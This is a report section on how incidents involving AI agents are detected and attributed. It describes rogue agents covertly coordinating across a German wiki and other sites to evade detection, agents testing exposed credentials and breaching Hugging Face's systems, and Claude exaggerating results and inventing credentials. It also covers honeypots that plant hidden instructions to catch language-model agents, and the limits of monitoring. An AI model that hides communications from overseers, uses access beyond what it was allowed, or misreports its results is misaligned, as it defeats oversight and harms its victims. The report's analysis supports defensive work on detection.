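Within hours of the report, other people began looking for the same agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer group that found likely activity by the agents on at least 14 sites, including a chemistry wiki for school pupils. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation.

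In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the results of six sets of investigators. All the investigators they spoke to had found more than ten sites. One had counted 18, and Von Arx's group had collected credible reports of 23. The investigators looked for text that also appeared on the German wiki, similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions, such as the frequency of cancer in Iowa.

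Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a trace that agents left in an unlikely place, a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The agents had requested one of the university's web addresses tens of thousands of times, and the page recorded the text they had put into their requests. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, used that text to connect the agents with searches of an FBI crime database.

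Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals live in an area from two incomplete counts, and it could be applied here. Suppose that one group finds 18 sites and another, working separately, finds 20, with 12 sites on both lists. The second group has found two-thirds of the first group's sites. If it also found two-thirds of all the sites that exist, the total is:

20 ÷ (12 ÷ 18) = 30

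The two groups together would have found 26, leaving about four undiscovered. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find. Neither was true in September 2026, because most investigators started from the same wiki data and searched for the same phrases. Both groups would tend to find the same easy sites, which would make the estimate too low. Agents from another developer, with different tasks and behavior, might not appear in the searches at all. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there."

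On 26 September, Axios reported that AI companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes. This figure is hard to compare with outsiders' findings because the result depends on what counts as one episode. The German wiki could count as one incident, 3,700 named agents or 18,000 messages. If the companies counted each run of an agent, a few busy sites could account for a large share of the total. If they counted affected organisations, outsiders had found fewer than one in a hundred of them.

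The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, an automatic database, created at least two entries for the German wiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (OECD, 2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (OECD, 2026) dates it to spring 2024. Anyone using the database to study trends would count the incident twice, both times in the wrong year.

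### Instruments that run all the time

The wiki researchers found their evidence by searching for it two months later, whereas a radiation network takes readings before anyone suspects an accident. Some internet instruments also run continuously, although their operators built most of them for other purposes.

#### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, imitates a poorly protected computer and records attempts to break in. It has no legitimate users, so nearly every visit is suspicious. Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began using such servers in 2024 to look for AI agents. Its researchers hid instructions in the text that a visitor's software would read. A language model might obey them, but a conventional attack program would ignore them. The researchers also timed each visitor's responses, because a person would take longer than a language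 model to read the text and type an answer.

In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential AI agents. That is roughly one in a million, so a test that mistook just one ordinary attempt in a million for an AI agent would produce about eight false detections. Using two separate tests makes such errors less likely, but the result is still better evidence that AI attacks were rare at the time than that exactly eight had occurred. A low count could also mean that agents had learned to ignore hidden instructions.

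A decoy credential, a simpler version of the same idea, is a password or key that no honest user has any reason to try, and it alerts its owner when someone does. On 10 July 2026, OpenAI's agents found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and tested them. If one had been a decoy, it would have alerted its owner the day before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. The alert would have shown that an intruder was collecting credentials, but not that the intruder was an AI.

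#### Malware collections

VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs and lets security researchers search the collection. Malicious software that uses an AI model may contain plain-language instructions to the model or an access key to a commercial AI service. In 2025, researchers at the security company SentinelOne searched a year of uploads for such keys and found more than 6,000 different ones in more than 7,000 files, but many programs contain a key only because a careless programmer left it there.

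A key's format often reveals which company issued it, but an investigator has to ask that company which customer received it. The collections also contain only what someone chose to upload. They would have been of little use for identifying the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model remained on OpenAI's computers and only its commands and data reached the victim.

#### Government threat reports

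Government cyber centres receive information from many victims, so they can notice changes that no single company would see. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. A developer of an open model may have no record of how people use it, so victims' reports can be the only evidence of misuse. But a trend cannot show whether a developer's account of one incident is accurate. The centre would have to release details to show that, and victims may have given those details in confidence.

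#### Internet measurements

Systems that measure internet shutdowns already monitor network access much as gamma networks monitor radiation. One of them, IODA, is run by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and tests whether addresses in each country respond to small messages. It also tracks the announcements networks exchange about which addresses they can reach, and monitors stray traffic from each country. When all three signals fall together, a fault in one instrument is an unlikely explanation.

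Such measurements made a government denial in Afghanistan hard to believe. On 29 September 2025, internet access failed across the country. The Taliban government denied that it had imposed a ban and said that old fibre-optic cables were being replaced. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, recorded a near-total loss of traffic on both mobile and fixed networks soon after 5 p.m. local time. Service returned about two days later. Cable repairs would be unlikely to cut off competing providers at almost the same time and then restore them together.

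This method works because a shutdown affects millions of addresses whose normal behaviour is known. An AI agent produces very little traffic by comparison. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place over about 108 hours:

17,600 ÷ (108 × 60) ≈ 2.7 actions a minute

A popular website receives far more requests than that every second, and encryption hides their content from anyone watching the network. Only Hugging Face was in a good position to notice, because it could see what the requests did to its servers.

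The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes a proposal by Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, for the United States and China to monitor AI agents' activity in real time. The article argues that such monitoring is needed because no system caught either the Hugging Face intrusion or the wiki messages. But Hugging Face's own monitoring did detect the intrusion, so the case also supports better monitoring by possible victims, which would not require an agreement between the two governments.

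### Attribution

To attribute an AI incident, an investigator has to establish that an AI was acting rather than a person, identify the model, and then find out who was running it. Evidence that is convincing for one step may be useless for the next.

Speed and volume are the most common signs of automation, but ordinary software shows them too. The agents on the German wiki differed from ordinary software in that they wrote varied messages, responded to the moderator's deletions, and worked on difficult questions of the kind developers use to test models. They also called one another agents. A person could have imitated any of this in a few posts, but could hardly have done so in 18,000.

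The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI:

| Evidence | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| About half the usernames suggested a link to OpenAI | Anyone could choose such a name |
| Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses | Many other customers use it too |
| OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the wiki | They might have been investigating another party's agents |

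None of these three pieces of evidence would have been enough alone, but together they made OpenAI by far the most likely source. The company then acknowledged that it was. The visits are the strongest evidence, because very few people had any reason to look at a dormant German wiki before the story became public. Most of the smaller sites that volunteers found later lack such confirmation. Axios reports that volunteers could read what the agents had written there but in most cases could not tell which company was running the agents.

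Hugging Face had good evidence of what the agents did but very little evidence of which model ran them. Its disclosure of 16 July described an autonomous system operating through many short-lived computing environments, but left open whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards removed or an open one. Its logs showed the agents' actions, which are weak evidence of the model's identity because different models can issue the same command.

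#### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. ESET's researchers found the program on VirusTotal and named it PromptLock. PromptLock used an open model from OpenAI to write parts of its attack while running. ESET said from the start that the program appeared to be a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that it had seen no real attacks.

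Researchers at New York University soon identified PromptLock as their own. They had built it for a study of AI-driven ransomware and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, without marking it as research. They said it would not work outside the laboratory. ESET added this information to its announcement but maintained that the program was the first known example of its kind.

Both positions are reasonable, because they answer different questions. ESET had correctly described what the file could do and which model it used. Nothing in the file revealed that its makers were academics, and many news reports treated it as the work of criminals. The shared collection worked well for detecting the file, but it was the makers who disclosed where it came from. If they had kept quiet, PromptLock might still be recorded as a criminal group's experiment.

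#### Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign that used its Claude model. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

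Several security specialists criticised the report for its lack of technical evidence. Companies that publish such findings normally include "indicators of compromise", such as the network addresses and files that the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their logs for signs of the same attack. Anthropic published none and did not name the targets. Some critics also doubted that the model could have worked with so little human help, and pointed out that the report was also an advertisement for the model's abilities.

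Anthropic's report contains a partial answer to each objection. The company said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders had a chance to check the account privately. It also said the attackers had mainly used widely available security tools, which would make a list of files much less useful than usual. It acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes invented credentials, which would be an unusual admission in an advertisement.

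These answers make it more plausible that the campaign took place, but they add little support for the attribution to China, because the use of widely available tools is almost no evidence of who used them. If Anthropic had published network addresses and the times of individual attacks, a suspected victim could still have looked for matches in its own records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026. Anthropic could have published these details without naming the victims, unless the details would have exposed a source or an ongoing investigation. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is even harder to check from outside, because a victim's logs show which commands arrived but not whether a person or a model decided to send them.
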